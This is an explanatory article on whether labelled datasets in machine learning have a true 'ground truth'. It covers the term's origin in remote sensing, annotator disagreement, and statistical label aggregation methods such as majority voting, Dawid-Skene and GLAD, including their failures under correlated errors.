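# Can a ground truth be assumed for machine-learning labels? Disagreement, commerce and evaluation

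## What "ground truth" means in machine learning

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the labels that people treat as correct when they train or test a system. Many programs that sort, score or rank things depend on such labels. People look at thousands of photographs, scans or sentences and record an answer for each, and engineers then build a program to reproduce those answers. The term is older than machine learning, and since at least 1971 researchers have doubted whether "truth" is the right word.

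### Labels, training and accuracy

Supervised learning is machine learning from labelled examples. Suppose a company runs a discussion site and wants a program to flag toxic comments. It collects 10,000 comments, each called an item. The company, called the client, writes instructions on what counts as toxic and pays annotators to label each comment toxic or not toxic. Often several annotators label the same comment, and somebody merges their answers into a single label.

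The engineers then use 8,000 of the labeled comments for training and hold back the other 2,000 as a test set. During training, the program guesses a comment's label, and a procedure compares the guess with the recorded label and slightly adjusts the program's internal numbers to bring the next guess closer. Jaton (2024), in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, points out that engineers use one part of the annotators' work to build the algorithm and the rest to evaluate it.

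The usual score is accuracy, the share of test items on which output and label match:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test items, $\hat{y}_i$ is the program's output for item $i$, $y_i$ is its recorded label, and the bracket equals 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. A program that matches 1,800 of the 2,000 labels has an accuracy of 90%.

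High accuracy can mislead when one label is rare. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of a model that makes 36,524 predictions and never predicts an event that happened 25 times. The model is 99.93% accurate but useless. The more important problem here is that $y_i$ stands for what an annotator recorded, not whether the comment really is toxic. If the annotators mistook sarcasm for abuse, a program scores higher by repeating their mistake than by recognizing the sarcasm.

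### From the field to the dataset

Woodhouse (2021), in *On 'ground' truth and why we should abandon the term*, traces the term to a poem of 1833, where it meant a fundamental truth, and then to American military papers of early 1964 on aerial reconnaissance, where it had a more literal meaning. An aircraft carried a sensor over a target, and people on the ground recorded what was there. One of the 1964 papers called for hourly weather reports for the day before the flight, photographs of the target, airport logs and an analysis of every exposed material. Woodhouse could not find the first use, but the evidence points to a military origin. By 1965 civilian scientists were using the term in remote sensing, the study of the earth's surface from aircraft and satellites.

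Hoffer (1971), in *The Importance of "Ground Truth" Data in Remote Sensing*, reported that the term had already "fallen into disfavor". Field staff made errors, so the "truth" was sometimes false, and so many variables were involved that one could wonder what the truth was. Hoffer preferred "surface observations", but that name did not catch on.

A NASA manual shows how the term met supervised learning. Joyce (1978), in *Procedures for Gathering Ground Truth Information for a Supervised Approach*, describes a project to map land cover in Mississippi from the Landsat satellite. The satellite's scanner took one reading for each 0.45-hectare cell of land. Field agents visited sites of around 16 hectares, at a rate of about six a day, and wrote down what grew there. The project called these places "training sample sites", because their readings served to "train" the computer to "recognize" a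 soybean field or a pine forest elsewhere. (Joyce still put both verbs in quotation marks.)

In the Mississippi project, the scanner measured reflected light from orbit, and the agent stood in the field and looked at the plants. When their results differed, there was good reason to believe the agent, who had information that the scanner lacked. *Ground Truth Sampling and LANDSAT Accuracy Assessment*, an account of mapping work for siting nuclear power plants, treats a ground truth determined independently of the remote sensing data as the key to any accuracy assessment.

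The label on a toxic comment lacks that independence. The annotator reads the same words as the program and has no equivalent of visiting the field to check the label. Asking the comment's author what they meant would not settle the matter either, because a person can write something vile without meaning to.

Even in remote sensing, labels no longer always come from field visits. Elmes and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for training data error in machine learning applied to Earth observations*, list field visits, existing datasets and outlines traced on sharper images among the usual sources of training data. Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, calls ground truth "typically a mythical entity" and cites a study of Amazonian land cover in which experts labelling such images agreed 92.1% of the time on primary forest and 48.8% of the time on second growth.

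For language the gap is wider still. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, looks at GoEmotions, a dataset of 58,000 comments from the website Reddit that annotators tagged with 28 categories of emotion. One comment reads "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five annotators gave five different answers:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
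- gratitude
- approval and desire

The published consensus kept only emotions that at least two annotators had chosen, so the dataset labels the comment as approval, although three of the five had not chosen it. Kucharski compares this with a contest to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock show, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The average guess was within a pound of the true weight. The crowd could be right because the ox had a weight that someone could measure.

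Some machine-learning tasks have a true answer that can be checked. *Ground truth (machine learning)*, a wiki copy of Google's glossary entry, begins with the definition "Reality. The thing that actually happened", and its example is a model that predicts whether a first-year student will graduate within six years, which is known once the six years have passed. But the term is also used for the label on a Reddit comment, and definitions now differ. IBM's *ground truth* presents ground truth data as the correct labels for each input. The standards bodies ISO and IEC are much more careful in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), which defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for a labelled item and notes that the term does not imply a consistent match with the real world. *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023) more bluntly describes ground truth as what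 the system assumes to be true.

Under the ISO definition, every labelled dataset has a ground truth, because the values in the label column are the ground truth. Google's definition requires those values to match reality. Much of the confusion comes from people who show that a dataset meets the ISO definition and then talk as though it met Google's.

### Four claims in one assumption

Getting from a column of labels to the truth takes four separate claims:

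1. Each item has one correct label.
2. Where a correct label exists, labelling finds it.
3. The label does not depend on who asks, pays or labels.
4. The label measures the concept that the system is meant to handle.

Any of these four can fail while the other three hold, but people seldom state them separately, perhaps because all four hold in the easy cases. Woodhouse, who wants to retire the term, allows one legitimate use, for clear-cut categories: "The field is wheat: true or false?" An inspector can check the field, and the farmer and the farmer's bank would get the same answer.

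In the toxic-comment example, suppose somebody writes "Typical of you lot" under a news story about rowdy football fans. One annotator reads banter between rival supporters, and another reads contempt for a group of people. Both read carefully and followed the same client's instructions, and neither would change their answer on reflection. The comment therefore doesn't have one correct label. The client could tighten the instructions and rule that any sneer at a group counts as toxic. That would produce a single answer, but only because the client chose it, and another client could choose differently. Woodhouse sees a milder version in land cover, where forest and woodland lie on a continuous range and somebody has to decide where to divide them. Joyce's pine forest also had a dividing line of this kind, at 75% of the area of the tree crowns.

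A correct label can exist even when annotators have no way to find it. A botanist with a leaf and a fruit in hand could name a tree's species, but a photograph taken from across a valley in winter shows neither, so even careful annotators could not identify the species from it. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), who argue in *Position: Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* that people construct every ground truth through a series of choices, give a real case from Mars. Researchers cataloguing fresh impact craters counted a crater as fresh only if they had one image of the spot without it and a later image with it. Some fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because no spacecraft had photographed the place in time.

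The correct label for damage to a car can depend on the client. An insurer may call damage severe when the repair would cost more than the car is worth, while a breakdown service may call it severe when the car cannot move. Damage to an old hatchback with a crushed door and a sound engine is then severe for the insurer and minor for the breakdown service. Each definition gives a definite answer that a trained assessor can find, and that answer measures exactly what the client cares about. A third company that obtains the insurer's dataset will misread the labels if it takes "severe" to be a property of the car alone. Labels can also depend on the annotators, which is one reason to look at their working conditions. In *Whose Truth?*, Miceli (2022) studied the outsourcing firms that produce ground-truth data, whose workers have little contact with the rest of the production chain.

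In the tumour example, everybody can agree and still be wrong. Högberg and colleagues note that radiologists disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier readings. But suppose that radiologists labelling scans as malignant or benign all apply one standard and always reach the same answer, whoever pays them. Their labels then accurately record how a scan looks to a radiologist, but the hospital wants a system that detects cancer. A biopsy, in which a pathologist examines a piece of the tissue, may later show that a shadow they labelled malignant was harmless. Where biopsy results exist, engineers can use them as the labels, which puts the engineers in roughly the same position as the field agent in Mississippi.

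Measurements taken on the ground can also miss the quantity of interest. Woodhouse describes a study of albedo, the share of sunlight that a surface reflects, on the Greenland ice. Weather stations measured it well, but over a patch of at most 346 square metres, while one satellite pixel covered about 214,000. The stations overestimated the albedo of the wider area by up to 10%, because their small patches missed the larger variation in the ice. Researchers had often blamed the satellite for the mismatch because they treated the station as the "ground truth". The satellite figure was better for climate models, which need the average over a large area.

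### The mushroom dataset

A popular teaching dataset shows how people can come to treat a choice about labels as a fact. Jeff Schlimmer donated *Mushroom* (1987) to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. It has 8,124 rows covering 23 species. Each row lists 22 characteristics, such as cap shape, odour and habitat, and has one of two labels, edible or poisonous.

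The source was a field guide with three categories: definitely edible, definitely poisonous, and "of unknown edibility and not recommended". Schlimmer merged the unknowns into the poisonous class, as the documentation states. But the rows don't include species names or show which labels were merged, so a user who opens the file sees 4,208 edible mushrooms and 3,916 poisonous ones and can't tell which of the 3,916 the guide listed as definitely poisonous. Högberg and colleagues point out that nobody knows how many papers would have reached other conclusions with all three classes.

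Grouping species of unknown edibility with poisonous ones makes sense for someone foraging for food, who should avoid both. But for a toxicologist who wants to learn which traits go with poison, it makes some labels false or unsupported, because the column headed "poisonous" records something closer to "not known to be safe". A test set drawn from the same file cannot expose the difference, because a program that outputs "poisonous" for a species of unknown edibility is marked correct.

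The labels can't be checked against real mushrooms, because the rows describe hypothetical samples generated from the guide's descriptions. *Mushroom data creation, curation, and simulation to support classification tasks* (Wagner, Heider and Hattab, 2021) reports that the method of generating them was never published and that the labels are suspiciously easy to predict. Odour alone has a correlation of 0.91 with the class, and a simple linear method can separate the two classes. The original documentation, *Mushroom Database* (1987), reports that Schlimmer's program levelled off at 95% accuracy after 1,000 examples. It also repeats the field guide's warning that no simple rule determines whether a mushroom is edible. The high scores reflect how regular the file is and don't show that a model could safely identify edible mushrooms in the wild.

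Teachers still use the dataset to show beginners how classification works, and researchers still publish on it. One later paper, *Classification and selection of the main features for the identification of toxicity*, says the unknown class was merged "for the purposes of this study", although the merger dates from 1987. It also reverses the proportions, reporting that 52% of the mushrooms are poisonous and 48% edible.

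## The case for one hidden true label behind noisy answers

When annotators disagree about an item, the item can still have one correct label. Three people with stopwatches will record different times for the same sprint, even though the sprint had one true duration. People who defend the idea of ground truth similarly hold that each item has one correct label, that annotators report it with errors, and that a statistician with enough reports can estimate both the label and the errors. The method works well when a correct label exists, annotators err independently, and they do better than guessing.

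Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write this idea as an equation that they adapt from survey research and psychology:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $Y_{ijt}$ is the label that annotator $i$ gives item $j$ on occasion $t$, and $\mu_j$ is the hidden true label. Everything else is error. Some of it comes from the item ($\beta_j$), such as a blurred photograph, and some from the annotator's lasting habits or gaps in knowledge ($\rho_i$). The rest comes from the occasion ($\sigma_{ijt}$), such as a tired afternoon. In their example, an annotator without medical knowledge twice marks a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false. The same annotator marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" correctly once and incorrectly once. Both claims have answers that anyone can look up, so it is fair to call these differences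 errors. (They also give a version with a separate truth for each annotator, for tasks such as judging hate speech.)

### Majority voting

The simplest way to reduce the errors is to take a vote. Suppose five annotators each label a yes-or-no item correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are right:

$$\binom{5}{3}0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 \approx 0.94$$

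If five independent annotators are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 94% of the time. With nine such annotators, it is right 98% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and better than chance, adding more of them brings the majority ever closer to certainty. If they are worse than chance, the majority is less accurate than a single voter. Five independent annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

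Now suppose that all five annotators are wrong about the same 20% of items, perhaps because those items are sarcastic comments that all five read literally. Every vote is 5–0, and the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single annotator. The client gains nothing by paying for five labels instead of one, and fifty more annotators who read sarcasm the same way wouldn't help either. Each annotator is 80% accurate in both cases, so the client can't tell from individual accuracy how much a vote will help.

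Real panels fall somewhere in between. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and used the majority answer of 100 human annotators as the reference. On the main dataset the panel's majority was right 72% of the time, when independent errors would have given about 94%. Kohli converts the correlation between errors into a number of effective votes:

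$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Human annotators did better, with ten labels worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. But Kohli drew those ten labels at random from the pooled answers to each item. The calculation therefore captures the fact that some items divide people more than others, and misses any mistakes that particular groups of annotators share. The true human figure could be lower.

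### Weighing annotators without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless annotator as much as a careful one. Weighting the votes by accuracy requires knowing how accurate each annotator is, and measuring that seems to require the correct answers. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate accuracy from patient records when nobody has the correct answers. According to *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988), the data came from five anaesthetists who rated the same patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale.

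The model starts with a hidden true label for each item, which falls in category $k$ with probability $p_k$. Each annotator then has a confusion matrix, a table of how often they record each label for each true category. An annotator who catches 70% of toxic comments and passes 95% of harmless ones has this matrix:

| True label | Records "toxic" | Records "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 70% | 30% |
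| Not toxic | 5% | 95% |

A matrix is more informative than a single accuracy figure because it distinguishes an annotator who misses abuse from one who labels too much as abuse. On the four-point scale, each anaesthetist's matrix has 12 free error rates, making 60 for all five.

With the true labels in hand, anyone could fill in the matrices by counting. With the matrices in hand, anyone could estimate the true labels by Bayes's rule. Dawid and Skene had neither, so they alternated:

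1. Make a first guess at each item's true label, for example from the share of annotators who chose each category.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and count how common each category is and how often each annotator confuses one category with another.
3. Use the resulting matrices to recalculate the probability of each true label for each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

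The third step uses the formula

$$P(\text{true label of } j \text{ is } k \mid \text{labels}) \;\propto\; p_k \prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

where $\pi^{(i)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$ is the probability, from annotator $i$'s matrix, of the label they recorded if the truth is $k$. This procedure is a case of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm, which Dawid and Skene call "slow but sure".

For example, three annotators, Ann, Bob and Cal, might be right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, whether the true label is yes or no. Half of all items are truly yes. On one item, Ann votes yes, and Bob and Cal vote no. If the truth is yes, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If the truth is no, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of yes is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, so the majority is probably wrong. Bob and Cal are only slightly better than chance, so their two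 votes together carry less weight than Ann's. The result also depends on how common yes items are. If only 5% of items were truly yes, the same votes would give yes a probability of about 17%, and the majority would probably be right.

It may seem like magic that the method can find out that Ann is right 90% of the time. The information comes from how often the annotators agree. In this example, with yes and no equally common, two annotators with accuracies $a$ and $b$ agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives

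$$2 \times \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2b-1)$$

Ann agrees with Bob on 58% of items and with Cal on 58%, while Bob and Cal agree with each other on 52%. Let $s = 2a-1$, where $a$ is an annotator's accuracy. Then $s_{\text{Ann}}s_{\text{Bob}} = 0.16$, $s_{\text{Ann}}s_{\text{Cal}} = 0.16$ and $s_{\text{Bob}}s_{\text{Cal}} = 0.04$. So $s_{\text{Ann}}^2 = 0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, $s_{\text{Ann}}$ is 0.8, and Ann's accuracy is 90%. Bob and Cal each agree with Ann more than with each other because Ann gives the true label more often than they do.

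With only two annotators, there would be one equation and two unknowns, so the model would not be identifiable, which means that no amount of the same kind of data could determine all its unknown values. Walter and Irwig compare the number of independent counts with the number of unknowns in the general case, where annotators may err at different rates on yes and no items. Two annotators provide three independent counts for five unknowns, and three provide seven counts for seven unknowns. With a fourth annotator, there are more counts than unknowns, and the extra counts can be used to test the model.

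Walter and Irwig also apply the method to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three radiologists looked for thickening of the lung lining. All three saw none in 1,513 of the men, and all three saw it in 34. Measured against the majority answer, the radiologists appear to miss 15%, 25% and 16% of cases. The hidden-label model estimates that they miss 24%, 36% and 25%. The majority figures are too low because, when two radiologists miss the same case, the majority answer is that the man has no thickening, so their misses are not counted.

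The method also does well in some tests where the true labels are known. *BayesPath* (2026) applies a variant of it to the labels from an AI model that names the organ in a tissue slide, labelling each slide several times. Without using any true labels, the variant identified the model's main errors, such as mistaking heart for muscle, and a comparison with the known organs confirmed them. But *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) found that, on datasets with many labels per item, methods with confusion matrices had lower average accuracy than majority voting. They were more useful where labels were scarce or poor.

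### Easy and hard items

Dawid and Skene's model treats all toxic comments as equally easy to recognize. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that assumption in 2009 with a model called GLAD, which estimates a skill for each annotator and a difficulty for each item:

$$P(\text{annotator } i \text{ labels item } j \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i \beta_j}}$$

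Here $\alpha_i$ is the annotator's skill and $\beta_j$ is the item's ease. An annotator with skill 2 is right 98% of the time on an item with ease 2, and 62% of the time on one with ease 0.25. Skill is negative for an annotator who has misunderstood the task and reliably gives the opposite answer. GLAD reverses that annotator's labels and uses them as evidence.

Whitehill and colleagues first tested GLAD on simulated annotators labelling simulated images, half of which were easy and half hard. GLAD got 4.5% of labels wrong, against 8.4% for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2% for majority voting. They then paid people online to sort 100 computer-drawn creatures into male and female by the direction of their horns. The correct labels were known because a program had drawn the creatures, and GLAD was more accurate than majority voting at every number of labels per creature from two to eight.

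A third test asked people whether smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment, which tightens a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched the reference labels on 78% of the photographs and majority voting on 72%. This is weaker evidence than the test with the creatures, because the reference labels came from two certified experts and the paper says that even experts find the distinction difficult. The result shows only that GLAD agreed with those two experts more often than majority voting did.

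GLAD assumes that every item has a right answer, even at the extreme of difficulty, where the best annotator has only a 50% chance of giving it. If one careful annotator reads the comment "Typical of you lot" as banter and another reads it as contempt, GLAD can only treat the comment as a very hard item. It returns a probability that the comment is "really" toxic and cannot return the answer that both readings are sound. Dawid and Skene's model has the same limit. Because both models assume that every item has a true label, the labels they infer are not evidence that true labels exist.

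The mathematics is also not fully settled. According to *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), when Dawid and Skene proposed their algorithm, nobody understood under what conditions their model was identifiable. Later proofs covered special cases, but the question was still open in 2021 for models that include item difficulty.

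### Errors that annotators share

Even where a true label exists, the calculation for Ann, Bob and Cal has a second solution, because the products of their $s$ values stay the same if all three values change sign. The agreement rates therefore fit equally well if the three are right 10%, 40% and 40% of the time and every true label is the reverse of what we thought. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, point out that the analyst has to choose between the two solutions by making an assumption, for example that one particular annotator says yes more often on yes items than on no items. This is usually safe, but less so for questions where a popular misconception leads most people to the wrong answer.

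Independence is a much bigger problem. The model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one annotator's mistake does not make another's more likely. Walter and Irwig call this assumption convenient but often dubious, since clinicians with similar training tend to misjudge the same patients. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, discuss a similar difficulty in tests for schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. A dipstick and a urine filter may both give a false alarm for a patient who has blood in the urine for some other reason. Annotators who learned the task from the same bad example may likewise make the same mistakes.

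The earlier example of Ann, Bob and Cal, with accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, can show the damage. This time Bob and Cal attended the same misleading training session. Both are right on 55% of items, both are wrong on 35%, and they disagree on 10%. Ann's errors are still independent of theirs, and errors are equally common on yes and no items. The first column below shows how often each pattern of votes occurs. The second shows how often it would occur if all three erred independently, with Ann right 59% of the time and Bob and Cal each right 95% of the time.

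| Odd one out | Ann 90%, Bob and Cal 60%, with shared errors | Ann 59%, Bob and Cal 95%, all independent |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 53% | 53% |
| Ann | 37% | 37% |
| Bob | 5% | 5% |
| Cal | 5% | 5% |

The columns are identical, so even a million more labels from these three people could not show which explanation is correct. Dawid and Skene's method assumes independence, so it will fit the second. When Ann disagrees with the other two, the method estimates less than a 1% chance that she is right, but she is right on 85% of those items. Its final labels are correct 64% of the time, while Ann, whom it rates as the unreliable one, is correct 90% of the time.

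Walter and Irwig recognized this danger in their own X-ray data. Their model estimated that the second radiologist was the least accurate, but they note that the results also fit correlated errors by the first and third. Three radiologists provided just enough counts to estimate the model, leaving none to test whether the errors were independent. A fourth would have allowed a test, though they warn that such tests often miss real dependence.

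Modelling dependence helps only if the analyst knows which kind to model. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) studied rival models of how medical tests depend on one another. According to a summary from the NIH, the US medical research agency, the estimated error rates changed with the model, and the data could rarely show which model was right. Koukounari and colleagues add that, with ten or fewer tests, statisticians typically struggle to distinguish two common forms of dependence. A client with five labels per comment would face the same difficulty. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives the estimates for three tests by hand and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

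Assuming that errors are independent can still be reasonable. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* compared several ways of detecting a gene variant and found no convincing evidence of correlated errors. Laboratory methods that work differently have fewer causes of error in common than people who read the same instructions.

Dependence between judges can even help an analyst who knows its pattern. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) describes judges who each say yes half the time, whatever the truth. When the true label is yes, they tend to agree with each other, on either yes or no. When it is no, their votes split more evenly. A single vote is worthless, but with enough judges the size of the majority reveals the true label almost perfectly. A method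 that assumes independence gets no information from these votes, however many judges take part. Balasubramanian and colleagues also got better results than the classical methods on three real tasks with AI judges, one of which involved toxicity.

### What gold labels can repair

Checking some of their work is the quickest way to choose between the two explanations of Ann, Bob and Cal. On 200 items with known answers, Ann would get about 180 right and Bob and Cal about 120 each, which would rule out the second explanation. GLAD can use such gold labels too. Whitehill and colleagues fix the known answers, which they call "clamping", and estimate everything else. According to the NIH summary, even a small percentage of gold-standard cases made Albert and Dodd's estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

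*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) measured the benefit of adding gold labels in a simulation of repeated AI labels. Without gold labels, the hidden-label model overestimated the share of positive items by 21 percentage points when the AI's labels barely separated the two classes. When the AI did worse than chance, the error was 30 points, because the model's estimates moved towards the solution with the two labels swapped. Gold labels for 10% of the items removed nearly all the bias in both cases.

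Gold labels for a sample of items can't add information that the votes on the other items lack. In the earlier example, five annotators all misread sarcasm. A gold sample would show that they are right only 80% of the time, but their votes on the remaining items would still be 5–0 whether they were right or wrong, so no weighting could separate the correct labels from the incorrect ones. Kohli found much the same with the AI judges. On the main dataset, weighting each judge by its accuracy against the known correct answers raised the panel's score only from 72.0% to 72.2%, far short of the 94% expected from independent judges.

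The gold labels also have to be right. If the expert who supplies them went to the same training session as Bob and Cal, the check will wrongly favor Bob and Cal over Ann. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) takes a more cautious approach and calculates the whole range of accuracies that the data allow when the reference is imperfect. A researcher can narrow that range by assuming something about how the errors of the test and the reference are related, but the narrower range is only as reliable as that assumption.

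Hanada and Futami show how to check a program's stated probabilities without gold labels, for example whether about 80% of the comments it calls 80% likely to be toxic are in fact toxic. Suppose an annotator says "toxic" for 80% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones. If that annotator marks 45% of a group as toxic, the true share is (0.45 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 50%. Two annotators are enough to estimate the error rates too, if the program's scores divide the comments into two groups with different shares of toxic ones. Without such a correction, collecting more comments generally doesn't remove the bias, and majority voting may not either.

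Their proof still assumes independent errors. It also assumes that, among comments with the same true label, the annotators' mistakes do not vary with the program's score. A program trained on the same annotators' labels could easily break this second condition, because it would tend to give low scores to the sarcastic comments that they fail to recognize as abuse.

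## How to tell a mistake from a legitimate disagreement

Dawid and Skene's method and its successors count every label that differs from the hidden true label as an error. That is fair when a tired annotator gets the claim about Venus wrong, but not when the two careful readers disagree about "Typical of you lot".

A label is an error if its annotator, or anyone applying the same standard, would withdraw it on reflection. Human label variation is a difference that would remain after such reflection, because more than one answer is defensible. Plank (2022) proposed the term in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, preferring "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be valid.

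A label can meet one half of the definition of an error without meeting the other. An annotator who clicked the wrong button will withdraw the label as soon as they see it. An annotator who believes that "savor" means "understand" may stand by a label based on that belief, so somebody else will have to check a dictionary and withdraw it. Researchers have found ways to test whether annotators stand by their own labels, but it is much harder to test whether they should.

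### Why disagreement is not always noise

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, argued against the custom of treating disagreement as a sign of bad work. They had asked online workers to read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms, such as "treats" or "causes". One sentence described antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus, and every worker chose "treats". Another said that antibiotics were in short supply during the Second World War, so people used DDT against the insects that carry typhus. Workers split on this one, mainly between "treats" and "prevents". A quick reader finds no clear relation between antibiotics and typhus in it, while a patient reader infers that antibiotics must treat typhus, because otherwise the shortage would not have mattered. A majority vote could easily give both sentences the same label and hide that only the first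 states the relation plainly.

To keep that information, Aroyo and Welty count how many workers chose each relation and calculate a clarity score for the sentence:

$$\text{clarity} = \frac{\max_r n_r}{\sqrt{\sum_r n_r^2}}$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of workers who chose relation $r$. If all of them chose the same relation, the score is 1. If eight chose "treats" and six chose "prevents", the score is 8/√(64 + 36), or 0.8. Engineers then give unclear sentences less weight when they train and test a system. The proportions stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence, whereas standard practice at the time was to show most items to a single annotator.

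People usually respond to disagreement by writing longer instructions, but Aroyo and Welty argue that this removes the disagreement without improving the labels. One of their examples is a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos" in the nation's capital. Guidelines from 2002 told annotators to treat geographic relations as static, so the official label places Lewinsky in the capital, although one clear reading is that she has left it. Annotators who follow the rule will all give the same label, even if many of them think it is wrong.

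Aroyo and Welty conclude that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" and is most closely related to agreement and consensus, which goes much further than their examples support. The typhus sentences show only that some sentences support more than one reading. If a whole crowd marks a true claim about vitamin D as false, the crowd is wrong. Aroyo and Welty also treat some labels as bad, because they filter out workers who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally agree with nobody else. They report that their measures are more than 90% effective at finding low-quality workers. But the filter could also remove a careful worker who disagrees with the crowd because nobody else in it knows a dialect.

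Plank takes a more moderate position. Assuming a single truth makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. It often makes no sense when annotators must judge whether a comment is toxic, or whether "I'm just mad at my agent" means yes or no as a reply to "Is everything OK?" In those cases, a majority vote keeps one plausible answer and discards the others. Some researchers drop the disputed items instead, but this wastes data and can make the trained system worse. Plank accepts that annotators also make plain mistakes, and calls for theoretical work on what separates an error from a hard case.

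The same argument now applies to the data that companies use to train chatbots, where annotators choose the better of two answers. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. *Dissecting Subjectivity and the "Ground Truth" Illusion in Data Annotation* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from seven conferences, calls it a "positivistic fallacy" to treat disagreement as technical noise. But some disagreement is technical noise, and anyone who keeps all of it will train a system partly on annotators' mistakes.

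### Five sources of trouble

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They distinguish five sources of trouble, each with its own remedies:

| Source | What goes wrong | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain the annotator, give feedback, or remove the annotator |
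| Ambiguity | The instructions do not settle the label | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Impossibility | The item does not contain enough information | Prepare the item differently or remove it |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or the categories |
| Identity | The wrong kind of annotator supplied the label | Filter the annotators |

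Identity is the least familiar of these. If a client wants to know which chatbot answers people prefer and an annotator secretly has an AI model choose, the label is useless even if a person would have chosen the same answer, because it isn't evidence of what people prefer.

Misjudging why annotators disagree can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. If unclear instructions caused the disagreement, the next group of annotators would disagree just as much.

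Some disagreements are hard to classify as error or variation. Suppose a photograph is so blurred that nobody can tell whether the animal in it is a dog or a wolf, and the form offers only those two answers. If one annotator guesses dog and the other guesses wolf, neither has made a mistake given the evidence available, so the difference counts as variation, even though at most one label is true. Harvey and colleagues would call this impossibility, and a "cannot tell" button would probably end the disagreement.

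An ambiguous sentence may still have only one defensible label. Chew and colleagues mention "There is a bird in a cage that can talk." The grammar allows a talking cage, but an annotator who chose that reading would surely withdraw it. Another sentence describes an avenue that runs less than three blocks to the sea. It follows that the sea "isn't even three blocks away" if the speaker is standing on the avenue, but the sentence doesn't give the speaker's position. The missing information makes this a case of impossibility. But the client could also resolve it by telling annotators to assume that the speaker is there, which makes it look like ambiguity in the instructions. Many items fit more than one row of the table in this way.

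Labels alone can't always show whether a disagreement is an error or variation. Suppose one annotator marks "Whatever you say, boss" as offensive and another marks it as inoffensive. In an illustration by Chew and colleagues, both annotators consider sarcasm offensive, but the second has missed it and would reject the label on a later look, so the label is an error. If the second annotator had noticed the sarcasm and thought it harmless, the difference would be variation.

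Whether a disagreement over an insult is a mistake depends mainly on the labeling standard. One annotator may always find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another never does, and each stands by the answer. Their disagreement is legitimate variation if the client asks for a personal judgment. But if the instructions say that only slurs count as offensive, the first annotator has made an error, even if they still find the comment offensive.

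### Asking annotators for their reasons

Annotators' reasons can reveal differences in interpretation that their labels don't. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), researchers asked annotators to explain their labels as they assigned them. Annotators who disagreed had often answered different questions, because they took different parts of a sentence to be its main point. In about 13% of the data, annotators gave the same label but read the text differently, so matching labels don't prove that annotators interpreted the text the same way.

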